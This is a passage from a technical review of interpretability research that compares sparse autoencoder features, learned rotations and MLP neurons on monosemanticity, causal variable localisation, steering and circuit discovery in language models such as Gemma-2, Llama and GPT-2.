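| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The SAE features did better on every dataset, and the larger SAE did better than the smaller one. But the neurons here are again coordinates of the hidden state, not MLP neurons. Fereidouni and colleagues also give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to a single label. A feature that fires on only a few inputs can get this score by chance, which may help SAEs, especially large ones.

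A unit can have high separability without being monosemantic. For example, a unit that outputs 1 for sport, 2 for business, 3 for science and 4 for world news would have a separability score of 1, even though it responds to all four topics. In the same study, Fereidouni and colleagues used a cruder measure that is closer to the usual meaning of monosemanticity. They listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech and checked how many units were on all four lists. The overlap was about 38 per cent for neurons and 18 per cent for the smaller SAE, so the SAE roughly halved this kind of polysemanticity.

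### Splitting and absorption

One objection to treating features as concepts is that a larger SAE often replaces one feature with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on some apostrophes and nothing else. Other features in their dictionary cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and in words like "don't".

This happens because of the loss. Suppose apostrophes in "we'll" produce the activation vector (1, 0.3) and those in "don't" produce (1, −0.3). A single apostrophe feature along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 in both cases. Adding features for the remaining differences removes the error, but then two features are active on each apostrophe, with a total strength of 1.3. Two specific features, one along each vector, also remove the error, and only one is active at a time, with a strength of 1.04. The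 loss is therefore lower with the specific features, and the dictionary ends up with no general feature for apostrophes.

Feature splitting is a problem because the dictionary size, which the experimenter chooses, partly determines which concepts get a feature. Splitting does not make features polysemantic, and narrow features may even be easier to describe.

Absorption is more damaging because it makes a feature's description wrong. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the token "lion". The general feature should fire on "lion" too, but the specific feature may prevent this.

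Say that "starts with L" adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and being the word "lion" adds (0, 1), so the vector for "lion" is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild every vector exactly:

| Word | Vector | Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Features along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lamp | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| lion | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

The second dictionary represents "lion" with only one active feature and a lower total strength, so both the L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active features favour it. It reconstructs the activations just as well, because "lion" always starts with L and the vector (0, 1) never occurs alone. But its first feature means "starts with L, unless the word is lion".

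The usual scores can easily miss this. Every word that activates the feature starts with L, so its specificity is perfect, and a random sample of text will rarely include the exceptions. An experimenter who switched the feature off to remove information about the first letter would not remove it for "lion".

More training data does not solve the problem of absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 to 500 million activation vectors, and those trained on less data often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption by forcing their early features to stay general.

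### Is there one right set of features?

If SAEs discovered the model's own units, different SAEs should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that there is no such canonical set. Their evidence, as summarised in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), is that features vary with dictionary size and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. Leask and colleagues also trained "meta-SAEs", which break another SAE's features into smaller parts. A feature for the Eiffel Tower, for instance, might break down into parts for Paris, towers and tourist attractions. Neither level is obviously the right one, so a feature described as monosemantic is not necessarily a smallest unit of meaning.

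SAEs with the same dictionary size can still find different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to make the matched directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

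Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. The two SAEs learned different features because the SAE loss has many local minima, and training ends up in different ones depending on where it starts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up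 activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how many of the other runs each feature reappeared in. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent of them. These results look much better than those for Pythia and Llama, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and they compared only decoder directions.

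They also found that the unstable features matter less. Switching off unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features fired less than half as often, and more of them responded to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

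Their explanation is that several concepts can lie close together in a small subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Neighbouring directions in that plane are only 18 degrees apart on average, so different sets of features can rebuild the data about equally well. Different runs recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly. A feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed better on the plane itself. The circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B may be ambiguous in the same way. If this explanation is right, the subspace is a property of the model, but the individual features inside it partly depend on the random seed.

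Training on more data makes features more reproducible, but it takes a lot of data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million vectors, 2 per cent of the features of a BatchTopK SAE matched the reference by the same strict criterion that Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Explanation scores did not rise steadily with more data, so a good score is weak evidence that another SAE would find the same feature. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the features remained unstable.

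Changing the SAE itself can also help. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are much more stable than TopK SAEs. In GPT-2, fewer than 1 per cent of their features were unstable, though they reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) instead require the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, so adding one unit of a feature's decoder direction to the activation vector raises that feature's pre-ReLU activation by exactly 1. Ordinary training allows the two directions to be almost unrelated, and features like this tend to have lower explanation scores. With the constraint, SAEs trained from different seeds were more similar to each other, and almost no features died.

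Greater stability across training runs makes research easier to reproduce, but it does not show that each feature represents a single concept. If absorbing "starts with L" into the "lion" feature lowers the loss, every run may do so.

### Would random features score as well?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning the right features. They began with artificial data made of 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 of the directions. A TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent, so the task was solvable. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in real models, the TopK SAE found 43 per cent and the three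 other types found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Another test used SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version's features had an average detection score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

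This is less damaging than it sounds, because the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction that training favours. More importantly, detection scores depend only on when a feature fires, which is determined by the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE learns its encoder freely. The scores should therefore be high if the encoder has learned something sensible, whatever the decoder looks like.

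A version with a random, frozen encoder is a better test of the scores, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Even that share is surprisingly high. A random direction with a high threshold fires only on the inputs that lie furthest along it, and these may be similar enough for a language model to describe.

A related control trains the SAE normally, but on activations from a language model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and found that the features could still get high detection scores, although hardly any of them reappeared across seeds. Even an untrained network's activations depend on the input tokens, so features can respond to particular words without the network having learned anything about them.

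Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The results also raise the question of whether features score better than neurons just because they fire rarely. Cunningham and colleagues considered whether the SAE's threshold gave it an unfair advantage, and in a further test they found that this did not explain the difference.

### More monosemantic, or monosemantic?

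The evidence that SAE features are more monosemantic than neurons is fairly good. Explanation scores, specificity ratings, manual inspection and labelled data all support this conclusion, and most of the objections above do not suggest that neurons are more monosemantic. The evidence is strongest for the comparison with residual stream coordinates, which are a weak baseline. For MLP neurons, it comes mainly from the two Anthropic studies, since Cunningham and colleagues' results were mixed.

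The evidence that the features are monosemantic in an absolute sense is much weaker. In one of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia, the average detection score was 0.72, where guessing gets 0.5, and a quarter of the features scored below 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one dictionary, not selected for quality, with correlation scores from −0.11 to 0.57. Poor descriptions surely account for some of these low scores, but because of absorption, even a high-scoring feature can have a systematic gap in what it responds to.

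All of these ratings also compare typical features with typical neurons. Someone who wants to change one particular concept would look for the best units for that concept, and a higher average rating does not guarantee that the best SAE features work better than the best set of neurons.

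## Do featurizers locate causal variables better than neuron sets do?

Learned rotations usually locate causal variables better than sets of neurons do, but SAEs usually do not. Three direct comparisons from 2024 and 2025 support this, although the gaps vary a lot by task and layer.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

Huang and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark for the first of these comparisons. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. They tested Llama2-7B on prompts it answers correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

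The *cause* score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes as intended, for example from France to Japan when the base is Paris and the counterfactual is Tokyo. The *isolation* score is the share of tests in which the other attributes, such as language, stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

An average near 50 means very little, because a swap can reach it by changing nothing, which gives perfect isolation but never causes the intended change, or by transferring everything about Tokyo, which causes the change but isolates nothing. Llama2-7B gets about 5 per cent of the prompts wrong even without a swap, so changing nothing would score roughly 48.

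| Method | What guides the choice of features | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts | Cities: cause | Cities: isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vector | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE | classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Neuron mask | interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
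| Multi-task neuron mask | interventions | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | interventions | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

(The last two columns are for cities that were absent from training. The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.)

The SAE's isolation score of 81.9 is less impressive than it looks because swapping its features rarely had any effect. For language, the setting with the highest average score left the model almost unchanged, with an isolation score of 91.8 and a cause score of 5.0. Country was the exception, with a cause score of 70.0, but its isolation score was only 40.4.

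The advantage of rotations over neurons is clearer, because both methods learned from the same interventions. Rotations led by 4 to 8 points with the basic loss and by 6 to 12 with the multi-task loss, which also penalises unwanted changes. The exceptions included Nobel laureates, where the neuron mask beat plain DAS by 2 points on new entities and by almost 10 on new prompts, mainly because the mask disturbed other attributes less.

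The comparison between neurons and SAE features was less even. Huang and colleagues used a classifier to select the SAE features that best predicted an attribute, but trained the neuron mask on the effects of swaps. They also decoded the SAE features without adding the reconstruction error back, so any damage from poor reconstruction counted against the SAE.

### Four SAEs for GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger removed the first of these problems by training the same kind of mask on neurons and SAE features. They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name when given five examples in the prompt. Every city name was a single token, and the test pairs came from the same cities as the training pairs, which should have made the task easier for the SAEs.

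They tested four public SAEs. One was a TopK SAE from OpenAI and one was a standard SAE with an L1 penalty. The other two were "end-to-end" SAEs, whose training also rewarded them for preserving the model's output, and one of these had to preserve the activation vectors in later layers too. The first number in each pair below is for changing the country and keeping the continent, and the second is for the reverse:

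| Features | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | City knowledge left after reconstruction, layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 94, 96 | 94, 96 | 100, 100 |
| Neurons | 71, 72 | 73, 72 | 100, 100 |
| TopK SAE | 73, 73 | 70, 70 | 88, 90 |
| Standard SAE | 43, 45 | 64, 62 | 77, 86 |
| End-to-end SAE | 54, 52 | 44, 39 | 83, 61 |
| End-to-end SAE, with later layers | 59, 57 | 44, 40 | 84, 76 |

Only the TopK SAE did about as well as the neurons. Making no intervention would score at least 50 here, and both end-to-end SAEs scored below that in layer 5. The DAS scores show that GPT-2 does store country and continent in separable subspaces.

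Chaudhary and Geiger note that their results are consistent with general progress in SAEs, since TopK SAEs also do better on reconstruction and sparsity. In 2024 it was reasonable to hope this pattern would continue, so the obvious next step was to test newer SAEs and larger models.

### The same mask on larger models

Mueller and colleagues ran that test in MIB. They trained masks in the same way over neurons, principal components and features from two public collections of SAEs, GemmaScope for Gemma-2 2B and LlamaScope for Llama-3.1 8B. They also ran DAS and a swap of the whole vector. This time, every SAE intervention kept the reconstruction error of the base input.

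The tasks were two-digit addition, the part of RAVEL about a city's continent, country and language, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, ARC (Easy), has school science questions. The other, MCQA, has questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the *position* of the right option and then looks up its *letter*. Suppose the base labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the counterfactual labels its options Q to T and the second is correct. Transferring the position from the counterfactual to the base should make the model answer B, the base's second letter. Transferring the letter should make it answer R. A method that transfers both variables together cannot pass both tests.

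The table gives the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers. The first number in each pair is for Gemma-2 and the second for Llama-3.1:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC: answer letter | 88, 88 | 82, 85 | 78, 84 | 70, 74 | 63, 68 |
| ARC: position | 76, 74 | 63, 69 | 64, 72 | 54, 55 | 43, 47 |
| MCQA: answer letter | 95, 94 | 84, 86 | 57, 65 | 73, 80 | 61, 77 |
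| MCQA: position | 77, 77 | 63, 66 | 52, 53 | 51, 58 | 44, 46 |
| Addition: carry | 31, 54 | 33, 47 | 32, 37 | 32, 38 | 29, 35 |
| RAVEL: continent | 75, 75 | 66, 68 | 63, 62 | 64, 64 | 48, 53 |
| RAVEL: country | 57, 58 | 53, 53 | 47, 48 | 49, 50 | 49, 47 |
| RAVEL: language | 62, 63 | 54, 58 | 50, 53 | 53, 55 | 45, 47 |

SAE features scored below neurons in all 16 comparisons, by about 7 points on average. DAS beat neurons in 15 of the 16, also by about 7 points on average. The gap between neurons and SAEs was about 3 points on RAVEL and about 10 on the multiple-choice tasks.

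Half of the RAVEL prompts ask about an attribute that should not change, so an intervention that does nothing would score about 50. The SAE scores of 49 and 50 for country are therefore not evidence that the chosen features encode country. Even DAS scored only slightly higher, averaging 57 and 58 over layers.

Mueller and colleagues write that masking SAE features was the worst method "across the board", apart from swapping the whole vector. But in their own results, SAE features beat principal components in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including all of those on RAVEL, and tied in one. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA was hurt on MCQA by having only about 100 examples to compute its components from. PCA did much better than the SAEs on ARC, where it also beat neurons at finding the position.

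Two further comparisons did not include an SAE. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, DAS averaged 86 per cent for the MCQA answer letter, while neurons averaged 46 per cent. Mueller and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They looked for the position and the identity of the repeated name in the outputs of a few attention heads, and scored the results by squared error, so lower is better. DAS and neurons were almost tied on position, at 2.20 and 2.22, but DAS was better on identity, at 2.08 against 2.35.

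### Averages and best layers

Mueller and colleagues also report each method's score at its best layer, and the ranking is less clear there. In Qwen, the 40-point gap between DAS and neurons on the answer letter shrinks to one point, 95 against 94.

A mask can succeed in the last layer by selecting nearly every neuron, so its success there does not show that neurons are as good as featurizers. In earlier layers, the vector that contains the letter also contains other information that must not be transferred with it. DAS could separate the letter from this information at almost every layer of Gemma-2, which raises its average score across layers. A drawback of this average is that it includes layers where the model may not yet have computed the variable.

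Neurons matched or beat DAS at the best layer mostly on the answer letter, for which DAS could use only half of the dimensions. The position of the right option is a better test because no layer makes it trivial. DAS led on position in all five model and task combinations, although only by 1 point in Qwen and by 2 in Llama-3.1 on ARC. Its largest lead was 18 points, in Llama-3.1 on MCQA.

The other exception was addition in Gemma-2, where neurons scored higher than DAS, by 33 to 31 on average and by 43 to 35 at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 addition results as being at chance, so the gap is hardly evidence that neurons work better. Gemma-2 splits numbers into separate digits, and it is doubtful that either model uses a carry variable.

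At the best layer, SAE features beat neurons by one point in each of three cases: the carry, continent and language in Gemma-2. Neurons were ahead in the other 13 cases, by up to 19 points.

### Later entries and middling scores

A competition in 2025 invited researchers to submit new entries to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the part about causal variables, with two extensions of DAS that use nonlinear functions. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised the layer averages from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. It made no real difference for the carry (53 against 54). The organisers want more controls before they conclude that the model uses the new features. The competition widened the gap between supervised featurizers and neurons,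 but nobody entered a new SAE, so it did not test whether better SAEs could catch up.

Many of the scores in these benchmarks lie between chance and perfect, and an average does not show whether a method works moderately well everywhere or perfectly on only some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) shows this in GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a feature in the middle of the network that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78 per cent. Sorting the inputs by which pairs could be successfully swapped revealed that the feature tracked only C. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so swapping C looks like swapping the answer.

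The score was so high because copying only C from the counterfactual often produces the predicted output. Suppose A, B and C are each true half of the time. If C is true in the counterfactual, the output is true, as predicted. If C is false there, the output depends on "A and B" in the base, while the prediction depends on "A and B" in the counterfactual. These agree with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81 per cent, although the feature does not carry the answer. A score of 75 on RAVEL could likewise come from a feature that works for some cities and fails for others.

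### Why do SAE features fall behind neurons?

DAS learns from labels and SAEs do not. This is the most common explanation for the results, and it helps explain why DAS beats SAEs. The gap between SAE features and neurons must have another cause, because neurons also come without labels and MIB used masks with the same supervision to select from each. Labels alone also don't fully explain why DAS succeeds. In RAVEL, the adversarial probe had attribute labels but did not learn from interventions, and it did about as well as the SAE on new entities.

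**Reconstruction error** probably accounts for much of the gap on multiple-choice questions. Since only this error separates swapping every SAE feature from swapping the whole vector, an SAE mask should be able to match the whole-vector swap unless the error contains something important. These are the best-layer scores, again for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1:

| Variable | Neurons | SAE | Whole vector |
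| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC: answer letter | 99, 100 | 89, 94 | 100, 100 |
| ARC: position | 80, 82 | 70, 67 | 74, 72 |
| MCQA: answer letter | 99, 100 | 90, 99 | 100, 100 |
| MCQA: position | 84, 73 | 65, 65 | 77, 68 |

The SAE scored lower than the whole vector in all eight cases. A poorly trained mask could also produce this pattern, but the neuron masks scored within a point of the whole vector or above it every time. Swapping all SAE features at once would show whether mask training is the cause, because it involves no mask.

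Lost information does not explain the results on cities nearly as well. In Chaudhary and Geiger's tests on layer 1, GPT-2 still got 95 per cent of the facts right after the TopK SAE had rebuilt the vector, but the SAE scored 73 while DAS scored 94 to 96. In layer 5, when they changed the country, the end-to-end SAEs preserved slightly more facts than the standard SAE but scored 20 points lower.

**Features that combine concepts** are a more likely problem there. The TopK SAE in layer 1 changed the country in 95 per cent of tests but kept the continent in only 51 per cent. Absorption would have this effect. France is always in Europe, so an SAE can use fewer active features if its "France" feature also adds the direction for Europe. Swapping "France" for "Japan" then also swaps Europe for Asia. The label "France" would still look accurate, and the feature could pass the usual tests for monosemanticity.

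**Splitting** makes this harder because an SAE may have many features for particular countries instead of one for "country", and the mask has to include all of them. Chaudhary and Geiger's mask for changing the country swapped about 70 per cent of the TopK SAE's active features. Their loss did not penalise large masks, so changing the country may require fewer features, but the result shows no sign of a small, separate set of country features.

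Splitting also makes the mask harder to train. A feature's weight affects the swap in proportion to the difference between the feature's values on the base and the counterfactual. If a feature is active only for cities in Peru, that difference is zero for every pair without a Peruvian city, so those pairs provide no training signal for its weight. Most neurons differ at least a little between any two inputs, so nearly every pair helps to train their weights.

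A lack of training data cannot fully explain the gap between neurons and SAE features, however. Mueller and colleagues trained on about 300 examples for MCQA, 9,000 for ARC and 30,000 for RAVEL. The gap averaged about 9 points on MCQA, 12 on ARC and 3 on RAVEL, so it did not shrink steadily with more data. They also used one learning rate for almost everything and did not tune the methods exhaustively. Settings that suit a few thousand neurons may not suit a much larger set of rarely active features.

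The spread between the four GPT-2 SAEs shows that poor SAEs explain some of the early results. But GemmaScope uses JumpReLU SAEs, a newer design, and its features still scored below neurons when averaged across layers. Better SAEs might leave less of the activation in the reconstruction error. It's less clear that they would separate a country from its continent, because the training loss doesn't reward doing so.

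### Steering, and the choice of features

Researchers can also test features by steering, which does not require a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took lists of concepts from the GemmaScope SAEs, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tried to make the models bring those concepts into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

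3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives 0. This prevents a method from winning by forcing the word "bridge" into every sentence.

Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several methods that learn a direction from labelled text. The simplest of these, difference in means, subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. They also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and steer. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. The detection test included misleading texts in which a related word had a different meaning.

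The comparison shows that a small labelled dataset (144 examples per concept) can produce more useful directions than a large unsupervised dictionary. It did not include sets of neurons, so it is not evidence that neurons steer better than SAE features.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the problem was the choice of features. Researchers typically choose an SAE feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a concept may do little to make the model write about it. One feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature promotes words for hair, although it scored zero as a detector of those words. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy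 hair.

They measure this difference with an *output score*:

1. Project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified.
3. Take the token from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute (1 − rank/vocabulary size) × probability.
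4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without the intervention.

Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few of them were also good detectors. Filtering out features with low output scores raised the steering scores in Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
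| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original test, but their rerun without the filter already scored much higher than that test. They attribute the difference to changed instructions or an unstable rater. The filter improved on the rerun's score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. It also removes concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for the other methods cover every concept. The results therefore show that some SAE features steer well and can be identified with little computation, but not that an SAE has a good steering feature for any given concept.

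Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, extended the idea by using labelled data to choose and name the features. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and looked for SAE features that were active on many tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens elsewhere. After removing rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting. Again, the concepts were limited to those with a well-matched SAE feature, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts.

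Both replies weaken AxBench's case against SAEs. A similar objection applies to RAVEL, which used a classifier to select SAE features by what they detected. It does not apply to Chaudhary and Geiger or to MIB, which used masks to select SAE features by how swapping them changed the model's output. Neurons still did at least as well in nearly all of those two studies' comparisons.

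## Do sparse explanations of behaviour need learned features, or will MLP neurons do?

The comparisons above looked for one variable at one place in a network. Researchers also try to explain a whole behaviour, such as choosing "have" over "has", by finding a circuit, a small set of units across the network that is enough to produce it. Early comparisons suggested that circuits of neurons would be far larger than circuits of SAE features. Later work found that the difference arose mostly because those comparisons used the wrong neurons.

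### Two tests for a circuit

The units in a circuit, called nodes, are usually individual neurons or features at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts as two nodes. Some circuits also have edges, which show how strongly one node influences another.

Take the words "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". A convenient measure of the behaviour is m, the model's score for "have" minus its score for "has". To test a circuit, researchers replace the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over a dataset. This removes whatever those units carried about this particular sentence. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

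faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m in the full model − m with nothing intact).

If m is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 when every unit's activation is replaced by its mean, and 3.3 when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Completeness uses the same formula, but replaces the circuit's activations with their averages and leaves everything else intact. Despite the name, a low score is good. If m is 1.2 without the circuit, the score is 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour does not depend on the circuit.

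A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose either of two neurons in a model is enough to produce the right verb. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but the rest of the model also scores 1 because it contains the other neuron.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, so testing every unit separately would take too many runs. Researchers instead estimate each unit's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between two inputs by the gradient of m, then keep the units with the largest estimates. The gradient at one point can give a poor estimate when a unit's effect is nonlinear, so a method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two activations.

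### The early case for features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these tests to Pythia-70M on four types of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Replacing the activations of a few SAE nodes with their averages was also enough to destroy the behaviour, compared with hundreds of neurons.

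Human raters also found the features easier to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave randomly chosen features an average of 53 and randomly chosen neurons 33. For features and neurons from an agreement circuit, the averages were 62 and 30.

Marks and colleagues also used features to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained it on Pythia's activations to identify people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Its accuracy on balanced data was 62 per cent. Switching off the features that a person judged to be about gender raised this to 88.5 per cent. Switching off neurons instead raised it to only 75.5 per cent, even though the neurons were chosen using balanced data and the features were not.

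The comparison of circuit sizes had two problems. First, Marks and colleagues counted an SAE's reconstruction error as a single node, although it is an entire vector, and they acknowledged that this makes a fair comparison with neurons impossible. Leaving out the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Second, the neurons they used were the entries of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP blocks' outputs, none of which has a privileged basis.

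### A stronger neuron baseline

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each sentence type, they used 300 sentence pairs to select the units and 40 to test them. The SAEs had eight times as many features as the activation vectors had entries, and their error terms could again be nodes. As mentioned earlier, using MLP neurons instead of the MLP block's outputs made the circuits 100 times smaller, which closed most of the gap with SAEs. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

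A better way of estimating each unit's effect, called RelP, closed the rest of the gap. It uses a single gradient, but simplifies the model when computing it:

1. Treat the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation steps and the scaling that each nonlinearity applies as constants. What remains is linear, apart from a multiplication in the MLP blocks. (In Llama and most other recent models, an MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the block's input, one of which has gone through a nonlinearity.)
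2. Halve the gradient wherever two readings are multiplied. If they are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 12 for both, or 24 in total. Halving gives each a credit of 6, so the credits add up to the product.

The simplified model is used only to choose the units, and the circuit is then tested on the original model. *RelP* (2025) reports that these estimates match the measured effects of swapping activations more closely than plain gradient estimates do, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

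With RelP, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The results were similar when Arora and colleagues selected the neurons without paired sentences. In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, circuits of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and nearly as small as circuits of SAE features. For the 2B model, SAEs with 65,000 features did not give noticeably smaller circuits than SAEs with 16,000.

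Some of the neurons have a clear connection to the task. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 30, activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so what it represents depends on the sign of its activation.

This is good evidence that the earlier gap came largely from a weak baseline. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond verb agreement, which is a simple behaviour with an easy measure of success. A circuit of MLP neurons is also an incomplete explanation, because the test leaves the attention blocks running as usual and the 200 neurons are enough only in combination with them.

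### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tried a task that needs an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to trace these steps in another model.

Arora and colleagues used RelP to find 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that had a large effect on the answer. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories in the Anthropic study.

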